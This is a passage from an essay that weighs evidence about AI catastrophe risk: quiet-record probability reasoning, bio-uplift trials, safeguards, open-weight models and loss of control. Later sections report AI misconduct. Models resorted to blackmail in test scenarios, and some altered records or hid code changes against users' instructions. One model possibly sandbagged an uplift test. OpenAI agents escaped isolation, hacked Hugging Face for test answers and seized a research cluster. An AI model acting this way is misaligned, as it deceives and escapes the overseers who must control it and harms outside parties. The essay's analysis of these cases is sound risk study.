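| Threshold danger | 0.30 | 0.99 | 0.297 | 0.34 |
| Little danger | 0.50 | 0.995 | 0.498 | 0.57 |

Her total belief in danger has fallen from 0.50 to 0.43. Her belief in steady danger has fallen by more than half, but her belief in threshold danger has risen somewhat.

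Her belief in threshold danger rose only because her belief in steady danger fell, which raised the other two models in proportion to the belief each already had. The odds of threshold danger against little danger were 0.6 to 1 in 2022 and are 0.597 to 1 now, so she has learned almost nothing about whether a dangerous threshold lies ahead.

Two people can therefore both start with a 0.50 probability of danger, update correctly on the same record, and reach very different estimates. Someone who had assigned all of that 0.50 to steady danger would now be at 0.29, while someone who had assigned it all to threshold danger would still be at 0.499.

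### Which results are robust?

The 20 percent was arbitrary, so it is worth trying other yearly chances. The beliefs in 2022 are the same as before.

| Yearly chance under steady danger | Probability of four quiet years | Belief in steady danger, 2026 | Total belief in danger, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.96 | 0.19 | 0.50 |
| 5% | 0.81 | 0.17 | 0.48 |
| 20% | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.43 |
| 50% | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.38 |

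The four years without a catastrophe nearly rule out a 50 percent yearly chance of one but barely count against a 1 percent chance. Even if steady danger would have made a catastrophe certain by now, her total belief in danger would have fallen only to 0.37, because all that remained would be belief in threshold danger.

Whatever a person's starting beliefs, the quiet record multiplies their odds of steady danger against little danger by 0.41, as it did for the woman. If a worried person began with 0.4 on steady danger, 0.4 on threshold danger and 0.2 on little danger, their total probability of danger would fall from 0.80 to 0.74. If a sceptic began with 0.05, 0.05 and 0.9, theirs would fall from 0.10 to 0.07.

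The quiet years have not refuted steady danger. Elliott Sober's *Intelligent Design and Probability Reasoning* explains that a hypothesis can make an observation very improbable and still be probably true. Any particular hand of 13 cards has a chance of about 1 in 635 billion if the deal is fair, yet players don't conclude from their hands that someone has cheated. Evidence is comparative, so the 0.41 counts against steady danger only because the same record had a probability close to 1 under the rival models. The rule of three doesn't compare a rate with its rivals, which is one reason not to read its 95 percent bound as a 95 percent probability.

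The quiet record hasn't counted against the threshold model so far, because the woman happened to place her threshold beyond anything models could do by 2026. People can get the same result after the fact by moving the threshold to just above the latest model. Suppose she had instead admitted in 2022 that she didn't know where the threshold was, and had spread her 0.30 evenly over six levels of ability, which models would reach one a year from 2023 to 2028. Suppose also that if one of the first four levels was the true threshold, there was an even chance of a catastrophe by the end of 2026. Since models have passed those four levels safely, her belief in threshold danger would fall to 0.26 instead of rising to 0.34, and her total belief in danger would fall to 0.36. It is unfair to avoid that loss by naming a threshold only after models have passed the earlier candidates.

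### When events go unrecorded

So far the example assumes that everyone would know if AI had caused a catastrophe. But people could notice the catastrophe and miss AI's part in it. If the detection probability is the same every year,

probability of a quiet record = (1 − yearly chance × detection probability)^years

With a yearly chance of 20 percent and a detection probability of one half, the probability of a quiet record over four years is 0.9⁴, or 0.66 instead of 0.41. The woman's total belief in danger then falls only to 0.46. If nobody could ever detect AI's part, a quiet record would be certain under every model, so she should not change her mind.

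Poor detection weakens the evidence from finding nothing much more than the evidence from finding something. Sober examined this asymmetry in a 2009 article about the saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. One of his cases is the search for fossils intermediate between two species, as evidence about whether they share an ancestor.

Suppose, with invented figures, that an intermediate form certainly existed if they share an ancestor, and had a 10 percent chance of existing if they don't. Suppose also that searchers have a 5 percent chance of finding a fossil of any form that existed. The probability of finding one is then 0.05 with a shared ancestor and 0.005 without, a likelihood ratio of 10. The probability of finding nothing is 0.95 with a shared ancestor and 0.995 without, a ratio of 0.955. Finding nothing is therefore evidence against a shared ancestor, so the saying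 is strictly false, but the evidence is so weak that the saying is good practical advice about fossils.

The 5 percent cancels out of the first ratio but not the second, and the same happens with AI. If investigators would uncover AI's part in only half of all large attacks, each case they do uncover still counts fully as evidence, as long as they don't also report AI where it played no part. But the years in which they uncover nothing are much weaker evidence than they would be if investigators uncovered every case.

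### Smaller harms and warning shots

Catastrophes are so rare that a record of them changes slowly. Smaller harms can supply more evidence, but only if the risk models predict different rates of them.

A warning shot is a harmful event that falls short of a catastrophe but reveals a danger of the same kind. One example would be an attack that kills more than 100 people and in which AI made a difference. No such attack is on record. The woman judges that, even without a catastrophe, the probability of at least one such attack in four years would have been 0.70 under steady danger, 0.15 under threshold danger and 0.05 under little danger.

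The chances of no such attack are therefore 0.30, 0.85 and 0.95. Updating her 2026 beliefs with these figures lowers steady danger from 0.09 to 0.03 and leaves threshold danger at 0.34. Her total belief in danger falls from 0.43 to 0.37, or to 0.40 if investigators would have uncovered AI's part only half the time.

If she fears only loss of control, though, she might think such attacks are equally likely whether or not her fear is justified. In that case, their absence gives her no reason to change her belief.

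The calculation should also include the attacks that did happen. Under all three models, some attackers were bound to use chatbots, because a billion people use them. The fact that Tech Against Terrorism has collected more than 30 cases therefore has a likelihood ratio near 1. One well-documented case in which a group could not have killed anyone without AI would be stronger evidence than all the cases in which attackers merely used AI.

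Attackers copy one another and use the same few chatbots, so 30 cases should not count as 30 independent pieces of evidence. Much of what we learn from the thirtieth case was already clear from the first ten. If each case had a ratio of just 1.2 in favour of danger, multiplying all 30 ratios would give about 240, which would overstate the evidence.

For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events). From the interviews came 75 questions about events that might change someone's estimate of the risk that AI causes human extinction by 2100. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their own estimate of that risk. The most informative question was whether AI would cause deaths on a large scale and the response would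 be ineffectual. By their estimates, learning the answer would be, on average, about 6 percent as informative as learning whether AI will cause extinction.

The experts in *Conditional Trees* put the chance of extinction at 17 percent on average, and thought it more than twice as likely after some kinds of warning shot as without them. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the paper found this surprising. He agreed that a warning shot suggests AI is more dangerous than people thought, but said it could also make extinction less likely by frightening governments and companies into acting.

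He is right that there are two effects, and they need separate treatment. If the attack on more than 100 people had happened, the woman's belief in danger would have risen from 0.43 to 0.80. But if the public reaction had also halved the eventual chance of catastrophe under both danger models, her overall estimate of a catastrophe would have ended up slightly lower than before the attack, because half of 0.80 is 0.40, which is less than 0.43.

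A warning shot can also count against one particular danger. *My p(doom) is 17.42%. Here's why* describes the old fear that AI would jump straight from harmless to deadly. Its author became more optimistic after seeing several warning shots, because they suggest people will get a chance to respond. He writes that events have "disproven" the jump. That is too strong on Sober's account, because a few early mishaps are possible even if a jump is coming. But they are less likely in that case, so his optimism has some basis.

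### Conservation of expected evidence

The attack that never happened illustrates a general rule. Before looking at the record of large attacks, the woman's chance of finding one was

0.09 × 0.70 + 0.34 × 0.15 + 0.57 × 0.05 = 0.14

Finding one would have raised her belief in danger to 0.80, and finding none lowered it to 0.37. The average of the two results, weighted by their chances, is

0.14 × 0.80 + 0.86 × 0.37 = 0.43

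which is the belief she started with. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, gave this rule its name. For any hypothesis H and possible observation E,

P(H) = P(H given E) × P(E) + P(H given not E) × P(not E)

If an observation would raise someone's belief in a hypothesis, its absence must lower that belief, because the average of her possible later beliefs, weighted by how likely each is, must equal her current one. When the observation is unlikely and would raise her belief a lot, its absence lowers her belief only a little. So she can reasonably be far more alarmed by a single large incident than reassured by another quiet year, but the quiet year should still reassure her slightly.

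Yudkowsky was among the first to warn that AI could cause human extinction, but his best example cautions alarmists. In February 1942 Earl Warren, then California's attorney general, testified to a congressional hearing about Japanese Americans. When someone pointed out that they had committed no sabotage, Warren called this "the most ominous sign in our whole situation", because it convinced him that the sabotage was timed for later, like the attack on Pearl Harbor. The government later interned about 120,000 people.

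*Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence*, another of Yudkowsky's essays, argues that the absence of sabotage should have made Warren less suspicious. It grants that secret saboteurs might have waited, but people who were not saboteurs were even less likely to commit sabotage.

Warren was right that the lack of sabotage made it more likely that any saboteurs were waiting, just as four quiet years in the three-model example favour threshold danger over steady danger. His mistake was to treat it as evidence that saboteurs existed. A pessimist makes the same mistake if his belief in threshold danger rises from 0.30 to 0.34 and he concludes that the calm has confirmed his fears.

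### Beliefs that move in a predictable direction

The rule restricts only the average of a person's future beliefs, so someone can still predict which way her beliefs will probably move. In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), Joe Carlsmith imagines someone who is 80 percent sure that GPT-6 will be "scary smart". She puts the chance of doom at 50 percent if it is and 10 percent if it isn't, so her present estimate is 42 percent (0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 10). She expects to become more worried, because her estimate has an 80 percent chance of rising to 50, but she can't move to 50 in advance because it could also fall to 10.

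This is why someone could reasonably be more worried today than in 2022, despite four years without a catastrophe. Models improved enormously in that time, so anyone who fears what happens past some capability threshold should consider how much closer models have come to it, as well as the lack of a catastrophe so far.

Carlsmith compares this to a boat trip. A traveller thinks there is an 80 percent chance of a waterfall two miles ahead, and a 10 percent chance that the waterfall, if there is one, is big enough to kill her, so her chance of death is 8 percent. After a mile, she passes the place where there would be a sign if there were no waterfall, and sees none. She now knows there is a waterfall, so her estimate rises to 10 percent although nothing has gone wrong. It will drop to zero only if the waterfall turns out to be small.

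A person's estimate today should be no lower than the average estimate she expects to hold later, so she should think it at most 50 percent likely to double and at most 10 percent likely to grow tenfold. A sceptic who puts the danger at 0.1 percent should therefore be at least 99 percent sure that no future model, accident or argument will bring him to 10 percent. Carlsmith suspects that many dismissive people are not that sure. He found a similar problem in his own estimates, which more than doubled soon after he put the risk at 5 percent in 2021.

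Estimates can also fall without anyone learning that AI is safer. Lewis (2023), in *Rational predictions often update predictably*, points out that forecasts with a deadline normally drift downwards as the deadline approaches. Suppose someone is certain that the risk of a catastrophe is 2 percent a year, which makes her forecast for the next ten years 18 percent. After four quiet years, her forecast for the remaining six is 11 percent, only because there is less time left. Her estimate of the yearly risk is still 2 percent, so an optimist who cites the lower forecast as a sign that she now thinks AI is safer has misunderstood it.

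### People who count only half the record

Carlsmith recalls overhearing someone worried about AI say in 2018 that he would accept empirical arguments for concern but "only a priori arguments for comfort". Such a person would treat a deceptive model as a reason to worry but not treat an honest one as a reason for relief. This breaks the rule, because if he would have raised his estimate of the risk on hearing of an AI-assisted massacre, he has to lower it, at least slightly, for each year without one.

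Some pessimists do take the quiet record into account. In the comments on *Suppose AI assistants similar to Claude transform the economy. Now what?*, one writes that he is happy reality hasn't been "that sadistic with us so far". He tries to remember this when revising his estimate of the chance of doom, but says he won't rely on it in future. These positions are consistent, because a small reduction can leave a large risk.

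Optimists make the opposite mistake when they count every quiet year as evidence of safety but explain away every incident. They say that the attacker could have found the instructions elsewhere, that the model was an old one, or that the journalist exaggerated. Any of these explanations may be correct in a given case. But an optimist who would explain away any incident is treating incidents as equally likely whether or not AI is dangerous. That gives incidents a likelihood ratio of 1, so their absence also has a ratio of 1 and can't count as evidence of safety.

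This can happen with signs of danger as well as with harms. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) argues that AI is not on course to redesign itself explosively, because people still choose the objectives, data and search methods used in training. That was a fair point about 2025, but Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that its model Claude had led 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February. People were still supervising the work, and the increase doesn't prove that an explosion is coming, but anyone reassured by human control of every stage should now be somewhat less so.

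A person can check herself for either mistake by writing down, before an event, what she would conclude if it happened and if it didn't. Yudkowsky says scientists write down their predictions in advance for this reason. He illustrates the danger of not doing so with the witch trials that the German priest Friedrich Spee described in 1631. If the accused woman had lived badly, the judges took that as proof of guilt, and if she had lived well, they said witches pretend to be virtuous. Anyone who attended a single trial would hear only one of these arguments, and it might sound reasonable.

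### The objection that the numbers are invented

Nobody has measured the chance of four quiet years under threshold danger. A drug researcher can often take such figures from earlier trials, but there is no sample of worlds with advanced AI to take them from. The philosopher David Thorstad, whom Carlsmith quotes, once put the risk from AI at 0.00002 percent but is "not convinced" that estimating it makes good methodological sense. Carlsmith warns against taking tiny probabilities too seriously. Someone asked for the chance that the next American president will be a potato might say one in 10⁵⁰, then change it to one in 10⁴⁰ without having learned anything.

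Asking forecasters doesn't remove the problem. McCaslin and colleagues had only eight forecasters for most questions, and many of the answers were very quick judgments about unlikely events decades away.

The objection is right about the totals, so nobody should quote the woman's 0.43 as an estimate of the danger from AI. The objection also applies to her list of models, which may leave out the true one. For example, the danger may have been highest in 2023 and falling since.

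Several conclusions don't depend on the exact figures. Four quiet years are evidence against a constant yearly risk, and the higher the supposed risk, the stronger the evidence. They are little help in judging whether danger will begin at some future threshold, because the years before it would look almost the same either way. A quiet record is less reassuring if some incidents were missed. And if an incident would support a conclusion, its absence can't support the same conclusion.

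Leaving out numbers doesn't remove the difficulty either. Someone who calls the record since 2022 "very reassuring" is claiming that it would have been much less likely if AI were dangerous, which is a claim about a likelihood ratio. With invented figures, people can at least see which part of that claim they disagree about.

People can state very different figures and each be consistent. In spring 2023, for *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. After eight weeks of reading and discussion, the median worried participant put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse by 2100 at 20 percent, while the median sceptic put it at 0.12 percent.

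Rosenberg and colleagues also looked for events by 2030 that would change people's minds. To illustrate a useful question, they describe a sceptic who puts the risk at 1 percent and sees a 20 percent chance of some event. He would raise his estimate to 3.37 percent if the event happened and lower it to 0.41 percent if it didn't. Weighted by the chance of each outcome, those figures average about 1 percent, as the rule requires.

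One of the best questions they found was whether independent testers would discover that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Sceptics said this discovery would make them more worried, and the worried group said that years of progress without it would make them less worried. Yet for a typical pair of one sceptic and one worried participant, who began almost 23 percentage points apart, learning the answer would narrow the gap by an average of only 1.2 points.

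## Does the record of weaker models carry over to stronger ones?

Most of the record since 2022 comes from models much weaker than today's. The first ChatGPT could only answer in text, while current models can work alone for hours on a software project. Models can also improve a lot within a single year. ARC-AGI-3 is a reasoning test in which players must work out the rules of small, game-like environments. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that when the test launched in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the leading models scored under 1 percent. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup and 100 percent on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to results verified by ARC Prize and quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

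Scores on the previous test in the series span a slightly longer period. OpenAI's o3 scored 3 percent in May 2025 (Chollet et al., *ARC-AGI-2*, 2025), and GPT-6.2 Astra later scored 95.8 percent.

Both rises in scores show that the models in the record differ greatly from those now in use, so the track-record argument holds only if there is reason to think that the danger has not grown with the models' abilities. Skill at puzzles is a poor measure of danger, though, and neither rise means that AI became dozens of times more able. A test covers a limited range of difficulty, so a steadily improving model can pass through the whole range in months.

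### A model withheld for its hacking ability

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered too good at hacking for general release. It gave access only to selected organisations, mostly large technology companies, so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, urged governments to treat the model as a national security risk. It also pointed to an earlier jump in hacking ability with Claude Opus 4.6 in February.

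Sceptics replied that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on many hacking tests, and that its launch had led to no disaster. This was a small track-record argument, in which they took the uneventful release of one model as evidence that another was harmless.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) checked whether Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had similar cyber capabilities. The research group combined about fifteen tests, most of which measure how well a model turns a known software flaw into a working attack. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent interval of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. The two had looked equal partly because some comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview and because both models scored close to the maximum on several older tests. GPT-5.5's quiet launch was therefore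 evidence about a model weaker than Mythos Preview.

Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. In May, the number of serious flaws recorded by 21 large organisations was 262 percent above their 2025 baseline. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free use, and older models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money. In curl, a code library that experts had already checked very thoroughly, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

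Other assessments were mixed too. The British AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* called the model a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly. The journalist Tom Quinn reported that the institute could not determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

In *5 Takes on Mythos*, Fox sees "a dangerous threshold effect", but Epoch AI's figures suggest a rapid rise rather than a sudden jump. If Mythos Preview was seven months early, the old trend would have produced a model as good at attacks by about November 2026. Defenders who had planned for the old trend still had seven months less to prepare than they expected.

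### If the danger keeps doubling

An invented example shows how little a quiet past can prove when danger grows. Suppose that the hazard rate of a catastrophe is now 10 percent a year and has been doubling every six months. At a time t years from now, with t negative for the past, the rate is

h(t) = 0.1 × 2^(2t)

The chance of getting through a period safely is e^(−H), where H is the cumulative hazard, found by adding up the rate over the whole period. For the past four years,

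H = 0.1 / (2 ln 2) × (1 − 2^(−8)) = 0.072

so the chance of a quiet record was 93 percent. For the next two years,

H = 0.1 / (2 ln 2) × (2^4 − 1) = 1.08

so the chance of a catastrophe is 66 percent. If the hazard stayed at 10 percent a year instead, the chance over the next two years would be 18 percent.

The result depends heavily on how fast the hazard doubles. Every row below has the same rate today.

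| Hazard doubles every | Chance of four quiet years | Chance of catastrophe in the next two |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 93% | 66% |
| 12 months | 87% | 35% |
| 24 months | 81% | 25% |
| Never | 67% | 18% |

The scenario in the table with the highest future risk also gives the highest probability of four quiet years, 93 percent. The quiet years aren't evidence of danger, though, because a constant risk of 1.8 percent a year would have made them just as likely. That constant risk implies only a 3.5 percent chance of a catastrophe in the next two years, compared with 66 percent in the most dangerous scenario. Since the record was equally likely under both, it can't be used to choose between them.

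Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, published three papers in November 2026 that treat the danger from AI as a hazard that rises with capability. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, divides it into two parts. State hazard is the danger of having a model of a given ability in use, and it adds up month by month. Step hazard is the danger of training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. In symbols,

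hazard = (state hazard + step hazard × speed of progress) × e^(−S)

where S is the stock of safety knowledge. Quiet months with one model are evidence about its state hazard, but not about the step to the next model.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, uses numbers from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, but does not present them as estimates. The scenario begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when it surpasses top human experts at nearly everything. At full speed, this takes 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance that people lose control of AI. Gan places three quarters of the cumulative hazard in the last three months. On those figures, people would have a 71 percent chance of keeping control through the first 15 months and, if they did, a 65 percent chance of losing it in the last three.

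The rise is an assumption of these models, so they are not evidence for it. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) offers two reasons for it: stronger models are better at escaping control and more likely to develop aims that nobody wanted. The first is hard to dispute, but the second is one of the main things that optimists and pessimists disagree about.

Safety research can also slow the rise in hazard. In Gan's scenario, an ordinary amount of it would, on its own, halve the hazard about every eight months. If growing abilities alone would double the hazard every six months, together they would double it every two years, and the two-year risk in the table would be 25 percent instead of 66 percent. Gan stresses that nobody has measured how productive safety research is.

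### Telling a rising danger from a constant one

The number of smaller incidents could show which of these hazards is closer to the truth. Suppose that for every catastrophe there are 100 lesser incidents with the same causes. A constant hazard of 10 percent a year would produce about ten of them a year. A hazard that reached 10 percent by doubling every six months would have produced almost none in the first two years, one or two in the third and about five in the fourth. A constant hazard of 1.8 percent would produce about two a year.

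Growing press attention can create a similar rise, so the count should include only incidents that people would have noticed and linked to AI no matter what year they happened. The method also fails if the catastrophe has no smaller versions.

Repeated experiments avoid the problem of press attention. Researchers can give the same tasks to similar people each year, half with the newest models and half without, and see directly whether AI's help is growing. Several teams have now run this comparison on tasks related to biological weapons, though few have repeated it.

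### What experiments on biological uplift have found

The largest laboratory trial took place between June and August 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and gave 77 of them, chosen at random, access to the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. Over eight weeks, both groups worked without instruction on five tasks that together represented the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

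The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four people with AI did so (5.2 percent) and five without it (6.6 percent), so the trial found no significant benefit. METR (2026), a group that tests AI models, published an account by one of the trial's organisers, who had wanted to know whether AI's high scores on virology questions meant that novices could use it to do new things in the lab, and for these models the answer was mostly no.

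The null result is weaker evidence than it looks because so few people in either group succeeded. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. At the rates they observed, a trial of this size would have had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success. AI users also did somewhat better on four of the five tasks and got further through most of the intermediate steps. A later analysis pooling all the tasks estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial makes a very large benefit unlikely, but a moderate one remains quite possible.

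The result was very different for tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of biological problems, some of which allowed up to 13 hours of work. Participants with AI could use several models from 2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. They were 4.16 times as accurate as those who had only the internet, and they beat experts without AI on three of the four sets that had expert scores. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were not making full use of the models' abilities.

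In a third kind of experiment, people write plans. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, tested an unreleased model at Amazon with 527 participants across four kinds of weapon, 139 of them in the biological part. Some planned with the internet only, some used the model from the start, and some first planned without it and then revised their plans with it. Experts rated the plans without knowing who had used AI. An improvement counted as material only if it was statistically significant and at least a tenth of the rating scale, both for new plans and for revised ones.

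The model gave no material uplift for biological weapons, the least worrying of the four kinds. It did give material uplift for one of the others, but a retest after Amazon added safeguards found none. Nobody carried out any of the plans, so the ratings are experts' guesses about what would have worked.

Smaller trials have had mixed results. Gupta and colleagues list a 2025 trial by Anthropic, with eight to ten people in each group, in which Claude Opus 4 improved scores 2.53-fold and the weaker Claude Sonnet 4 1.70-fold. They also list a laboratory trial with eight people that found no benefit, and one with ten people that leaned towards AI but was too small to be conclusive. In November 2026, Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* described another small trial, which found no material uplift from either the American company's new open-weight model, Beam, or its Chinese rival, Kimi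 K3.

### Have models crossed a threshold?

These results suggest that there is no single threshold for biological danger. By 2025, models could help a novice answer questions meant for specialists, but it was not clear that they could help a novice do the hands-on work. An attacker would need both kinds of ability and, if the bottleneck argument is right, several other things as well.

The experiments may also have studied the wrong people. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that users with basic university training in biology may gain more than novices, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. A model could therefore give a biology graduate dangerous help while trials with novices still showed no effect.

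Even a much larger benefit might not suddenly turn AI from harmless to very dangerous. Forecasters surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* associated a finding of fivefold benefit in a future repeat of the laboratory trial with a doubling of the chance of a human-caused outbreak. Doubling a small risk is serious, but it is a much smaller change than the threshold model assumes. The forecasters' record on this subject is poor, though. They had expected 27 percent of the AI group to complete the core tasks, about five times the true figure.

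The laboratory result is also getting old. Its participants used o3, which scored 3 percent on ARC-AGI-2, and had mostly finished before o3's successors were released. Gupta and colleagues' July 2026 list of human trials includes no laboratory trial with a model from 2026. Anyone who cites the null result as reassurance about current models is extrapolating across at least a year of rapid progress, as the sceptics did with GPT-5.5.

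Developers' own tests haven't filled the gap. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) finds no clear trend in biological uplift across successive models. Claude Opus 4.6, for instance, showed less uplift than expected. The model may have recognised the test and done less than it could, in which case the lower result wouldn't reflect its real ability.

### Harmless, guarded or withheld

A model may have a clean record because nobody could do much harm with it, because safeguards stopped the people who tried, or because its developer denied them access. These reasons support different forecasts about stronger models, and the record alone doesn't show which one applies.

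Mythos Preview is the clearest case of a withheld model. The public couldn't use it in the weeks after April 2026, so the lack of a hacking disaster then was no evidence that it was safe to release. Epoch AI concluded that if access had been wide, defenders would probably have had to fix flaws much faster to prevent a big rise in successful attacks.

If safeguards explain why serious attacks have been rare, attacks will stay rare only as long as safeguards keep pace with more capable models. Suppose that a model without safeguards would lead to 20 serious attacks a year, and that safeguards prevent 95 percent of them, leaving one. If the next model could lead to 40, and its safeguards prevent only 90 percent, four would happen. Attacks would quadruple although the underlying danger had only doubled. A forecaster who knew only that there was one attack in the first year could not have predicted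 this.

There is good evidence that people can get past the safeguards on public models. In *Artificial Intelligence*, the US Government Accountability Office reports that in spring 2026 its investigators bypassed the safeguards of four leading chatbots and obtained workable attack plans within hours, though the information was not new. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6 percent of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive biological information despite the safeguards.

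Leaks in safeguards like these make the past lack of large attacks more reassuring, though they may be a bad sign for the future. If safeguards had blocked nearly all dangerous help, we could learn little from a low number of attacks about what happens when people get that help. Since many people could have got it and large attacks still didn't follow, something else must have been limiting the harm, such as a shortage of capable attackers or of the materials and skills they need. Those limits will still be there when someone finds a new way around a chatbot's refusals.

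Suppose, for illustration, that freely available help would have had a 50 percent chance of causing a large attack. If safeguards cut that chance by 95 percent, the chance of a quiet record was 97.5 percent, almost the same as if the help were harmless. If they cut it by only 40 percent, the chance of a quiet record was 70 percent, so the quiet record counts noticeably against the idea that the help is dangerous.

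The optimist's argument covers only the help that models could give so far. Plans assembled from public information may save an attacker weeks without making a much larger attack possible. The argument provides little evidence about a future model that removes another limit on attackers, for example by guiding an untrained person through laboratory work.

### Open-weight models as a natural experiment

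Open-weight models can help show whether harm has been low because the models are harmless or because safeguards restrain them. Their safeguards can be removed, as the Llama 2 hackathon showed, and Kapoor and Narayanan point out that they follow closely behind the best closed models. An ability that first appears behind a company's safeguards therefore becomes available without them some months later. If the safeguards kept harm from that ability low, the harm should rise after open-weight models catch up. If it stays low, the safeguards probably mattered less.

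Open models already outscore the median expert on questions about laboratory work with dangerous human viruses. Reflection AI compared Beam with 12 other open models on 100 such questions. All 13 scored between 48 and 61 percent, and 31 percent is enough to beat the median expert. One of them, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, has been free to download since August 2025. In the 16 months since then, nobody is known to have used an open-weight model in a large biological attack.

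That is real evidence against the view that written expertise is all that most would-be attackers lack. Its strength depends on how soon someone would have expected an attack. Someone who had put the chance at 30 percent a year should have given 16 months without an attack a probability of 62 percent, compared with 96 percent for someone who had put it at 3 percent a year.

The experiment has several flaws, most of which make the calm less informative:

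- An attack could take years to prepare, so 16 months may be too short.
- Investigators are more likely to miss AI's part in an attack when no company holds the chat logs.
- The largest open models need expensive hardware. Beam has 501 billion parameters, far too many for an ordinary laptop, although people can rent the computers to run it.
- There is no comparison group. Police work, laboratory security and the number of people who want to cause mass death may all have changed in the same months.

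The experiment is also mainly about misuse, because a model that acts without its user's permission is a separate danger.

Developers of open-weight models justify new releases by pointing to models that are already available. Reflection AI rates Beam's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond that of comparable open models, as limited. This comparison is sensible for a single release, since withholding Beam would not remove the other models from the internet, but it can hide a large increase in risk over many releases. If each of ten models raised the risk by 5 percent over the previous one, no developer would see a material increase, but the total risk would have risen by 63 percent (1.05^10 ≈ 1.63).

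The natural experiment also always lags behind the most capable models. If open-weight models were eight months behind in hacking, for example, they would reach Mythos Preview's level in about December 2026. The record of what people do with models that capable and without safeguards would only now be starting.

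## What does the conduct of deployed models show about loss of control?

Christiano bases his high forecast partly on how today's models behave. Some optimists draw the opposite conclusion from the same models, because chatbots mostly understand what people want and do it.

### The case for optimism

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope made this case in a 2023 essay, "AI is easy to control". They estimated the risk of human extinction from AI at 1 percent and called it "a tail risk worth considering" (quoted in Byrnes 2023, *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*). They compare AI models with children, most of whom grow up fairly decent even though parents and teachers can influence them only from outside. Developers have more control over a model, they argue, because they can inspect and change every number inside it, choose everything it learns from, and experiment on as many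 copies as they like. Pope has also disputed the "sharp left turn", a scenario in which AI suddenly becomes far more capable and departs from human values. Oregon State University's *The conscience of AI* reports that his essay on the subject won a $50,000 prize.

In 2023 Matthew Barnett, who later co-wrote the comparison with poisoned cookies, argued that one part of the problem, telling a machine what people value, had turned out to be easier than earlier writers suggested. In an example of Yudkowsky's, a machine asked to get someone's mother out of a burning building might do so by blowing the building up. Barnett pointed out that GPT-4 could judge everyday outcomes about as well as a person. Yudkowsky and others replied that they had always expected a capable AI to understand human values and thought the hard part would be getting it to act on them.

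Some later results also favour the optimists on that harder part. Anthropic had found in earlier tests that leading models sometimes resorted to blackmail in invented office scenarios. The company now blames internet text that portrays AI as evil and says newer models no longer resort to blackmail, according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. If so, developers found the cause of an alarming behaviour and trained it away. But Anthropic has since published other simulations in which models altered records or hid a code change against a user's instructions, so other kinds of misconduct remain.

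If the optimists' inference is sound, current training methods give models aims close to those their developers intend. More capable models would then mostly be more capable helpers, and loss of control would be an unlikely accident instead of the expected result. The inference would not rule out misuse, since a model that does what people want can also help a murderer.

It would also stop applying if developers changed their training methods. Byrnes asked whether everyone could agree to drop the argument if future powerful AI is trained very differently from the language models of 2023. That has partly happened. The 2023 models learned mainly from human writing and from people's ratings of their answers. Today's agents also undergo extensive reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, a grader (often a program) scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more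 likely.

### What agents did in 2026

The most serious known case began in May, during reinforcement learning at OpenAI. Agents the company had meant to keep apart found ways to leave each other messages and reach the internet. In July, agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the answers. They obtained some private data. They also gained full control of a research cluster at OpenAI, whose security alarm went off on 19 July. OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that one of its teams had noticed some of this activity in late May. No customer data was affected.

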